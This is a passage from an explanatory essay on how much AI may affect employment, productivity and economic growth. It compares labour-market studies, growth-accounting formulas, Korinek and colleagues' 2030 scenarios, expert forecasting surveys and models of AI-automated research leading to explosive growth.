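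A newer study from Denmark's central bank, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), found a large negative effect on employment in some firms. It used monthly payrolls to track firms that first reported using AI in 2023. It measured how far each firm's employment had moved from its 2021–2022 trend, and compared the result with firms in the same industry that didn't use AI. Relative to those firms, adopters' employment was about 6% below its earlier trend after two years and 11% below it by late 2025.

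All of that fall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below its earlier path. Larger adopters showed no clear change in total staff, though they moved some jobs from exposed to less exposed occupations. Across all adopters, employment was about 25% below its earlier path in exposed occupations and 7% below in other occupations. As in the American study, firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing more, and wages didn't change.

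Small firms may find it easier to leave a post empty when AI can do part of the job. Or owners who already planned to stay small may have been keener to try AI, and Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole difference. Two years is also a short time for estimating a trend, especially when it includes the recovery from the pandemic. But adopters and other firms followed their trends almost identically until 2023, and the gap then widened steadily.

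The Danish studies conflict less than they seem. Humlum and Vestergaard studied workers in particular occupations, most of whom already had jobs, while Bonin and colleagues studied firms and found that the main change was in whom those firms didn't hire. Bonin and colleagues could also follow firms for longer, and half of the effect they found appeared only after the second year. Small firms that adopt AI employ too few people to change the national figures.

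Bonin and colleagues also show that comparing industries can easily exaggerate AI's effect. Employment fell in the Danish industries most exposed to AI, but firms' adoption of AI accounted for only about a quarter of the difference between those industries and others. The rest arose because exposed industries had more shrinking firms, including firms that didn't use AI. Some of the American gap for young workers could have a similar explanation, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly guard against this by making comparisons within firms.

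French data show the same change in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can help with or perform the work. Fewer people have also left permanent jobs, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Similar findings in three countries make it more likely that AI is affecting recruitment, though a general slowdown in white-collar hiring after the pandemic could produce much of the same pattern.

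The order of events was different in British weaving, where wages collapsed long before the number of handloom weavers fell. A modern firm rarely halves a junior analyst's salary, but it can easily decide not to replace her when she leaves. Wages may therefore be a poor early warning this time, contrary to what Imas expects.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a theory of why a valuable technology might look disappointing at first. Before firms benefit from AI, they need to invest in training staff, organising data and redesigning work. National statisticians count a new server as investment, but they mostly treat the months employees spend redesigning a process as an ordinary cost. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity while firms are making these uncounted investments. Later it rises faster than true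 productivity, because the benefits are counted in output but the investment that produced them was not counted. This dip and rise looks like the letter J on a graph.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year. In the first year, the company moves ten of them from their usual work to reorganising it around AI. Sales fall by 10%, although those ten people are making something valuable, counted in the table at $100,000 per person per year. As the new system begins to work, the other employees produce more, reaching $125,000 each by the fourth year, when everyone is back at their usual work.

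| Year | Staff reorganising | Measured output per employee | Output including the hidden investment | Measured growth | Growth including the hidden investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | | |
| 1 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | $94,500 | $104,500 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 5 | $109,250 | $114,250 | 16% | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | $125,000 | $125,000 | 14% | 9% |

Measured growth is too low in the first year, so a statistician who saw only that year would conclude that AI had failed. Growth is too high in the third and fourth years, and someone who saw only the third would expect too much of AI. Both columns show the same output by the end, so the J-curve changes when the gains appear but not their total size.

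Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock-market values to estimate past hidden investment. If investors value a software company at far more than its buildings and computers cost, part of the difference may be the value of trained people and well-designed processes. After adjusting for hidden investment related to computers and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity was about 16% higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The method is harder to trust for AI today, because high share prices may instead reflect excessive optimism.

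The theory fits the history of factory electrification, when managers spent years learning how to arrange machines that no longer needed shafts. But supporters can use it to explain away any result, saying that firms are still investing if productivity stagnates and that the payoff has begun if it rises. By February 2026, Fortune was reporting a debate about whether the American economy had moved from investment to payoff (Ma, 2026). Nobody had agreed beforehand what the investment stage should look like, and official productivity had never visibly dipped.

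The J-curve could plausibly hide a modest gain from AI for a few years, but not a transformation of the economy. Suppose hidden investment in AI now takes 1% of all work time, or about 24 minutes of a 40-hour week for every worker. That would lower the level of measured productivity by about 1%, but if it stayed at 1% the following year, it would have no further effect on growth. To hide an extra percentage point of growth every year for five years, the hidden investment would have to reach about 5% of work time, or two hours a week for every worker, including cleaners and bus drivers.

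Researchers could test the J-curve theory by asking firms how many hours their staff spend on training and reorganisation for AI. If the hours are few, or have stopped growing, the J-curve can't explain continued slow growth. If the theory is right, firms that adopted AI early should also see gains first. The Danish firms that adopted it in 2023 would be a good group to follow, provided researchers measured their output as well as their employment. About half of all Danish adopters told the statistics office that AI had not yet been profitable. The J-curve implies this for the early years, but the result would also fit a disappointing technology.

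A fair test also needs a deadline. Most firms that adopted AI in 2023 should have finished their first round of reorganisation by 2029. If they are then no more productive than similar firms that waited, the hidden investment was probably worth much less than it cost. At the national level, the clearest support would be several years of faster growth in utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity, with the largest gains in the industries that had reorganised most. *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) argues that central bankers should look for early signs in individual businesses as well as in national data. Businesses could supply much of this evidence years before it appeared in GDP.

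### Free AI services

GDP also misses most of the benefit people get from free AI. A patient may find a free chatbot very useful for understanding a medical letter, but her use adds to GDP only what the company earns from showing her ads, if anything. If she would otherwise have paid someone to explain the letter, GDP could even fall.

In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated how much generative AI is worth to its users. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, and the average user wanted $98. They put the total benefit to Americans at about $97 billion in 2024, several times what American AI companies earned from the technology that year but only about 0.3% of GDP. The figure is rough, because people are bad at pricing things they have never had to buy, and the benefit must have grown since then with the number of users.

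Counting the value people get from free chatbots would make AI look more important than it does in official statistics, but counting similar benefits from earlier technologies, such as electric light at home, would make them look more important too. The value of free chatbots is therefore good evidence that GDP understates what AI has done for people, but much weaker evidence that AI has done more than electricity had at the same age.

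## How large an effect do economic models and forecasters predict?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The highest figures come from models of AI that can do nearly all human work. Most of the others fall between 0.1 and 1.5 points, and several of those use the same short formula with different numbers.

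### The shared formula

Daron Acemoglu first applied the formula to AI in 2024. In the published version, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

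Each task counts in proportion to its share of GDP. A task is "worth automating" if using AI saves more than it costs, even if AI only helps a person work faster. The last term reflects the fact that AI saves staff time but not rent or machinery. Suppose exposed tasks make up 30% of the economy, AI is worth using for a third of them, it cuts their labour costs by 30%, and labour accounts for half of their total cost. The gain is 0.30 × 0.33 × 0.30 × 0.50, or about 1.5%.

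The formula relies on a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If an activity becomes slightly cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. For example, if contract review makes up 1% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1% less labour and equipment.

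Clients may then order more reviews, and law firms may move staff to other work. Hulten's theorem lets economists ignore these reactions if the change is small and markets work well. Moving a lawyer from reviewing contracts to advising clients adds almost nothing to output by itself, because she was already worth about as much in either role. Otherwise, the firm would have moved her earlier.

This reasoning becomes inaccurate for large changes. If contract review becomes 90% cheaper and clients order only a little more of it, it shrinks to a tiny part of total costs, and further price cuts save very little. The formula is therefore least reliable for forecasts of the largest effects from AI. The error is small for moderate gains. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the formula yields 3.2% and the exact calculation yields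 2.9%.

### Why two estimates differ tenfold

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
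| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

All four of Aghion and Bunel's inputs are higher than Acemoglu's, and the differences multiply. With Acemoglu's figure for exposure and their own for the other three inputs, their estimate would be 2.3% instead of 6.8%. Also using his figure for the share worth automating would lower it to about 1%.

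**Exposure.** Acemoglu's 20% exposure estimate comes from the ratings in "GPTs are GPTs". That 2023 paper judged which tasks could take half the time with a language model. Aghion and Bunel found estimates ranging from 18.5% to 68%. They chose 60%, from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. That study didn't weight its results by GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that exposed work is spread fairly evenly across the economy.

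**Worth automating.** Both figures come from a 2024 study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It found that at the prices of the time, using AI would save American firms money on only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to AI in general for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel noted that computing was getting about 22% cheaper each year, which would raise the share to around 50% after ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach 80%.

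**Cost savings.** Acemoglu averaged the gains from two experiments, 14% in customer support and 40% in professional writing, to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for customer support, because workers in that experiment had improved over their first few months with the assistant. They also included an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left it out because it tested a single, very narrowly defined task. The average of the three gains is 40%.

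Acemoglu thought his total might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear right answer, while much of the remaining work depends on context. Adjusting for this lowered his estimate to less than 0.53% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel called their figure a possible lower bound because AI could also speed up research, but they warned that a few dominant technology companies could hold growth back.

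### Which inputs are out of date?

Acemoglu's 20% estimate for exposure now looks too low. By late 2025, people were making significant use of Claude for tasks that made up 14% of work in the American economy, according to a measure Korinek and colleagues use. The measure covers only one company's models and counts a task as half if Claude assists a person instead of doing it alone. The 2023 raters put exposure at roughly half of all tasks if AI had software that they had to imagine at the time, and agents can now use much of that software.

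The argument for the 23% figure is out of date too. Aghion and Bunel's fastest case had costs halving each year, but the price of a given level of AI performance recently fell by 80 to 90% a year, so price is much less of an obstacle than either calculation assumed. But use has stayed low for other reasons, such as the time firms need to reorganise. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about 10% of the work it could affect. Acemoglu's 23% could therefore still prove a reasonable forecast of use in 2034.

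Evidence on cost savings is the weakest. Estimates from conversations with Claude suggest that AI makes people about five times as productive at the tasks they bring to it. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's result with an estimate that applies the same framework to Anthropic's usage data and puts the gain at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. But conversations don't show how long people then spend checking or rewriting the results, and people mostly bring AI the tasks it is good at. Korinek and colleagues rely more on field experiments and assume current productivity gains of 35 to 57%, which would cut costs by 26 to 36%, a range that includes Acemoglu's 27%.

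Survey data provide a check on Acemoglu's total that doesn't require choosing each input. Workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues estimated that AI was saving 2.2% of all work hours by mid-2026. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's labour share gives a gain of about 1.2%, almost twice what he expected over ten years. If workers use the saved time to produce more, AI has already nearly reached his ten-year figure, even if the true saving is only half their estimate. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore probably too low, but the survey doesn't confirm Aghion and Bunel's, which would require AI to save far more time than workers report today.

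Other low forecasts add less support for Acemoglu's than independent estimates would, because they share some of his inputs. According to Cunningham's summaries, economists at the International Monetary Fund reused Acemoglu's figures for exposure, automation and savings to estimate a gain of 1% over five years for Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also used the 23% from the computer vision study, and predicted that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. An error in that figure would push all three forecasts in the same direction.

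Economists who start from different data tend to get higher figures. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected gains separately for 65 American industries and found AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The economist Jonathan Haskel used past investment in software and data to estimate a labour productivity gain of up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. His estimate appears in an abstract for a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

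### Savings that grow after the switch

The formula treats automation as a one-time saving, but Jones and Tonetti find that historically most of the gain came after machines replaced workers. A firm that switches as soon as a machine costs the same as its workers saves nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people, by at least five percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's historical data.

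Suppose a clerk and a machine both cost $20 for the same amount of work. Switching to the machine saves nothing at first, but if its cost falls by 5% a year while the clerk's stays the same, the machine does the work for about $12 after ten years. AI has been getting cheaper much faster than that, so an average saving measured in 2023 could greatly understate the saving in 2034. But if a type of work makes up 1% of the economy's costs, making it cheaper can save at most 1% of those costs.

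The formula also leaves out new products and better quality. An AI tutor for a child who would never have had a human tutor doesn't reduce the cost of any existing task. Some of electricity's largest effects came from products that nobody had bought before, such as refrigerators and radio, so a formula based on existing tasks in 1890 would have left them out.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a fuller model around the formula. It includes investment, wages and the time people need to find new jobs. They use it to compare three scenarios for the American economy at the start of 2030 with one that has no AI. The paper was published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that profits when people expect a lot from AI. The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios and don't think current data rule out any of them.

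In the model, AI directly affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. It affects everyone else, from electricians to cleaners, indirectly.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
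| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automated, not augmented | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. The economists estimate that it was only about 1.4% in mid-2026, so within three and a half years AI use would have to grow about threefold for the modest scenario, ninefold for the substantial one and twentyfold for the extreme one. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the share of work hours in which people use AI has been growing by about 30% a year. At that rate it would reach two and a half times its current level by 2030, slightly less than even the modest scenario requires. The other scenarios require much faster diffusion, perhaps through agents that run whole processes and so wouldn't appear in a survey of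 workers.

| Results at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
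| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

GDP rises much more than total factor productivity, which gains 3.1% in the substantial scenario. Most of the difference comes from investment. As AI takes over tasks, firms need more computers and data centres, and by 2030 the country has 14% more capital than it would have without AI.

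Wages outside cognitive work rise because workers in other jobs become relatively scarce. If AI lets architects and planners finish designs in half the time, more buildings can go ahead, but each still needs electricians. Former office workers would like those jobs, but changing occupation takes time, and in the model's more disruptive scenarios it takes much longer than it has in the past. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9% from its mid-2026 level and other employment rises by 4.6%.

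In the extreme scenario, the economy would be 32% larger than without AI, but workers' total income would be almost the same because labour's share would fall from 60% to 45%. Owners of capital would receive 81% more. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, would be enough to protect the incomes of cognitive workers. Labour's share would fall further in a few years than it did over several decades of British industrialisation, even if Allen's disputed estimate is right.

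### Why the wage forecasts are so uncertain

The wage results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 2.1% higher than without AI. If investors respond much more slowly than Korinek and colleagues assume, computing power stays scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and the average wage is 1.6% lower than without AI. If investors can supply as much capital as firms want at the usual rate of return, the average wage is 5.6% higher. In the extreme scenario, it is 9% below its level without AI under the first assumption and 30% above it under the second.

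Cognitive workers can lose through lower pay or unemployment. The main version of the extreme scenario assumes that their wages move halfway each year toward the level that would keep them all employed. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6%, but pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Recent hiring data fit slow wage adjustment better, since the Danish firms that adopted AI cut recruitment without cutting pay.

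The amount AI saves also matters. Korinek and colleagues modeled a version of the substantial scenario with the same AI capabilities but more automation, no new tasks, slower re-employment and scarce capital. GDP was still 7.2% higher, but workers' total income fell, and compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the economy's gain. The law office whose AI costs nearly as much as its staff has the same problem on a small scale.

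### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because their model has no advances in robotics. It also leaves out recessions, financial crises, government policy and catastrophic risks. In the model, a displaced analyst who becomes an electrician immediately earns an experienced electrician's wage, so it understates what individuals could lose. AI speeds up research in the model, but this adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, partly because research still needs laboratories and other physical work. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because better research doesn't lead to better AI in their model.

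The model also assumes that when the price of a cognitive task falls by 10%, customers buy only about 5% more of it, so the work needs fewer people. In Bessen's research on weaving, this price elasticity of demand, 0.5, is closer to that of American cotton textiles in 1995 than in 1810. The assumption may hold for tax returns but not for software or legal advice. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which lets readers try their own assumptions, reports that some outside reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

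Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too low given the available data. More than one thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Acemoglu was among the economists who commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask the reviewers to endorse the results.

### How the forecasts compare with steam, electricity and computers

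The historical estimates measure contributions to labour productivity, so comparing the forecasts with them requires some conversion. Acemoglu's formula measures only total factor productivity. According to Cunningham, Aghion and Bunel multiply total factor productivity by about 1.5 to get labour productivity, and the table does the same for Acemoglu. For the three scenarios, the table shows the gain in GDP divided by the number of people still in work, spread over the six years from 2024. The MIT Stone Center calculated the scenarios' yearly gains in total factor productivity.

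| Technology or forecast | Total factor productivity, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI: Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 0.1 |
| AI: modest scenario | 0.12 | about 0.3 |
| Electricity, United States, best period | | 0.20, or 0.37 with spillovers |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–1870 | | 0.38 |
| AI: Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | about 1.0 |
| AI: substantial scenario | 0.51 | about 1.5 |
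| Computers and communications, United States, 1995–2004 | | 1.50 |
| AI: extreme scenario | 2.10 | about 6 |

Even in the modest scenario, AI's effect is close to the one measured for electricity in its best period. Anthropic compares that scenario with the internet and describes the substantial one as bigger than the internet or the railways. By these figures, the substantial scenario is about as large as the whole computer and communications boom, which included the internet. It would also still be accelerating in 2030, whereas the computer boom faded after about ten years.

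The historical figures come from the best periods of technologies that had been in use for decades, while the forecasts cover AI's early years. Economists also estimated the historical figures afterwards, using data on actual investment, and may have missed many indirect benefits, especially electricity's. AI's predicted contribution can therefore match electricity's in the table even if AI matters less to daily life.

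Aghion and Bunel also forecast AI's effect directly from history. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–1932, and they suggest that AI could produce the same increase of 1.3 points. Using the American computer boom instead gives an increase of 0.8 points. But these figures include the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods. In growth-accounting estimates for the United States, electricity contributed far less, at most 0.37 points. More importantly, this method assumes that AI will have the same effect as electricity or computers, so the forecast can't be evidence that it will.

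The shared formula shows what AI would need to do to match electricity. Over ten years, 0.37 points a year of labour productivity is equivalent to a total factor productivity gain of about 2.5%. Exposure of 40%, use in 40% of exposed tasks, a saving of 27% and a labour share of 57% would produce that:

0.40 × 0.40 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.025

AI would therefore have to help with about 16% of all work and cut the labour cost of that work by about a quarter. It would have to help with only 9% of all work to match electricity without the spillovers. Matching the peak effect of computers for ten years would be much harder, because the total gain would have to be about 10%. Even with the 40% saving that Aghion and Bunel assume, AI would have to help with about 44% of all work.

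### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks the same people for forecasts about AI. It includes experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel estimated where AI would stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which electricity is at level 8 and the Industrial Revolution at level 9.

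| Average probability, spring 2026 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

Experts give AI a 70% chance of matching or exceeding the impact of electricity by 2040 and a 35% chance of matching or exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution, while the public expects a smaller impact.

Forecasts rose during the nine months between the surveys. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7, the level of credit cards, in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. Still, 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

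An average near 8 doesn't show how much of the expected effect comes from unlikely outcomes. If each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, an 11% chance of level 10 adds about 30 times as much to the expected effect as a 35% chance of level 8. The scale is too vague to take that calculation literally, but two people with the same average could still expect very different futures.

Most experts don't expect AI to match skilled professionals at nearly all office work before 2040, which helps explain why they give level 10 a fairly low probability. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, expects it in 2050. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, so these forecasts don't reflect later developments in AI.

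*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is a much more detailed survey about the economy. It collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on the survey. They forecast economic growth first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

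In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, outperform all freelance programmers and paralegals, and control robots that help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

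| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists' general growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are around 2% for the late 2020s and lower for the 2040s. The economists expect AI's boost to total factor productivity growth to be about half that of computers in the late 1990s by 2030, and about equal to it by 2050. These forecasts are compatible with the panel's view that AI will probably match electricity, because American growth stayed near 2% while electricity spread.

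The median economist thinks that even if AI progresses rapidly and becomes better than people at most work, growth would rise only to about the rate of the postwar boom. Karger and colleagues calculate that the extra percentage point of annual growth would still make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' general forecast. The economists also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by then, and they attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

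Economists most often attributed their low growth forecasts to slow diffusion, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, ageing populations and trade wars. Slow diffusion is a convincing reason to expect growth of only 3.3% before 2030, since even the best AI would have had little time to spread. It is much less convincing for the late 2040s, when firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt AI that was better than people and no more expensive. The 3.5% forecast for that period makes more sense if something other than adoption limits growth, such as tasks that stay slow however capable AI becomes.

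The sample is also small, because only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the growth forecasts.

Ordinary Americans expect faster growth than the economists do, at least when a model converts their views into growth rates. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, asking what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it. Typical answers implied that GDP would be 8.6% higher than without AI, very close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of responses implied gains from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

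Economists disagree widely too, especially about the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts for the late 2040s and got a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% a year. They found that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different progress in AI itself.

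## Could AI raise the rate of economic growth itself?

Electricity transformed daily life, but American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year while it spread. The best case for ranking AI above electricity is that AI might also raise the growth rate. Long-run growth comes mainly from new ideas, and a country with cheap power still needed people to think of them. If AI can do research, a country could add researchers by building computers. In *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones suggests that AI's effect on research could matter more than its effect on ordinary production, such as making shoes or cars.

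### Has growth been speeding up for thousands of years?

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history the world's population grew faster the larger it became. Food limited the number of people, so better technology mostly led to more people rather than richer ones. A larger population had more ideas, which anyone could copy, and those ideas allowed the population to grow further. The table shows the growth rates implied by population estimates like those Kremer used.

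| Period | World population, start to end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 0.04% |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 million to 425 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 to 1900 | 425 million to 1.6 billion | 0.3% |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion to 3 billion | 1.0% |

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. The ranking fits the theory, but it covers only five regions, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

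Critics doubt that the acceleration was continuous. Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the early population figures are too unreliable to show continuous acceleration, and that a few separate jumps could also explain the record. Even if the figures are accurate, they are consistent with separate jumps. They put the world's population at about 5 million in 5000 BC, which implies that it grew by 0.07% a year until AD 1, slightly faster than in the next 15 centuries. The English wage data described earlier also look more like a jump, with no productivity growth between 1300 and 1600 and steady growth afterwards.

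If growth normally accelerates, the steady 2% annual growth of the past 150 years looks like a pause in that acceleration, which AI could end. If growth came in jumps, each had its own causes, and the historical record can't show that AI will cause another. Either way, Kremer's loop has stopped working, because more ideas no longer lead to more people. People in richer countries began to have fewer children, and world population growth fell from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to below 1% today.

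### Why it matters that researchers could be built

Economists describe research with an "idea production function". A simple version is:

growth rate of ideas = constant × research input ÷ (stock of ideas)^d

Research input is roughly the number of researchers, and total factor productivity measures the stock of ideas. The exponent d describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, it estimated that research input must grow by about 3.1% a year to keep total factor productivity growing at 1%.

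A one-time increase in research raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If a country doubles its researchers and keeps the number there, productivity growth doubles at first. But as the easier ideas run out, growth slows to its old rate or lower, and technology ends up about 25% better than it would have been otherwise. Lasting growth needs a research workforce that keeps growing, which is difficult when populations stop growing and most talented people already have the chance to study.

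AI could remove this limit. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes an old loop in which more ideas led to more people, who then produced more ideas. In the new loop, which the review takes from Davidson's 2021 report, AI systems replace people. Making chips takes much less time than raising a scientist, and a better algorithm can increase the number of AI systems doing research without new chips.

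Whether this produces acceleration depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of their work. Suppose AI does all AI research, and its first doubling in efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so in theory an unlimited number would fit into four years. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and progress slows even though AI is improving itself.

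Feedback alone therefore isn't enough. Better chips have long made it easier to design better chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a stricter condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or outside computing power. It uses "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a model with this result must leave out some limit, such as energy, that would take over first.

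### When do the models predict explosive growth?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, sets out the conditions under which AI could speed up growth across the whole economy. If machines do all the work of producing goods, they can also produce more machines, so growth no longer depends on the supply of workers. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) also concludes that automating production alone would speed up growth dramatically. If machines do all the research as well, growth can become explosive.

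Production may not need to be fully automated if tasks can replace one another fairly easily. In a simplified version of the 2019 model, machines do all research and a certain share of production, measured by cost. Growth becomes explosive if:

1 ÷ (1 − machines' share of production) > d

The left side measures how much a better technology raises output once the economy has used some of the gain to buy more machines. If machines' share of income is 40%, close to capital's share in America today, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1.7%. That is too little to offset a d of 3.1. Machines would have to do all the research, and their share of income would have to rise to about 68%.

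*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between fields of research. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can help researchers in other fields. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

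In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. But the simulation starts by assuming that AI has completely taken over software research, which no AI has done yet. It also extrapolates recent rates of improvement in AI, which depended partly on fast-growing investment.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops separately. It gives software improvement about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself once AI has automated the research, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for chip production, in which AI and robots build more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. They imply that software, the loop that could get going fastest, is also the least likely to sustain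 acceleration.

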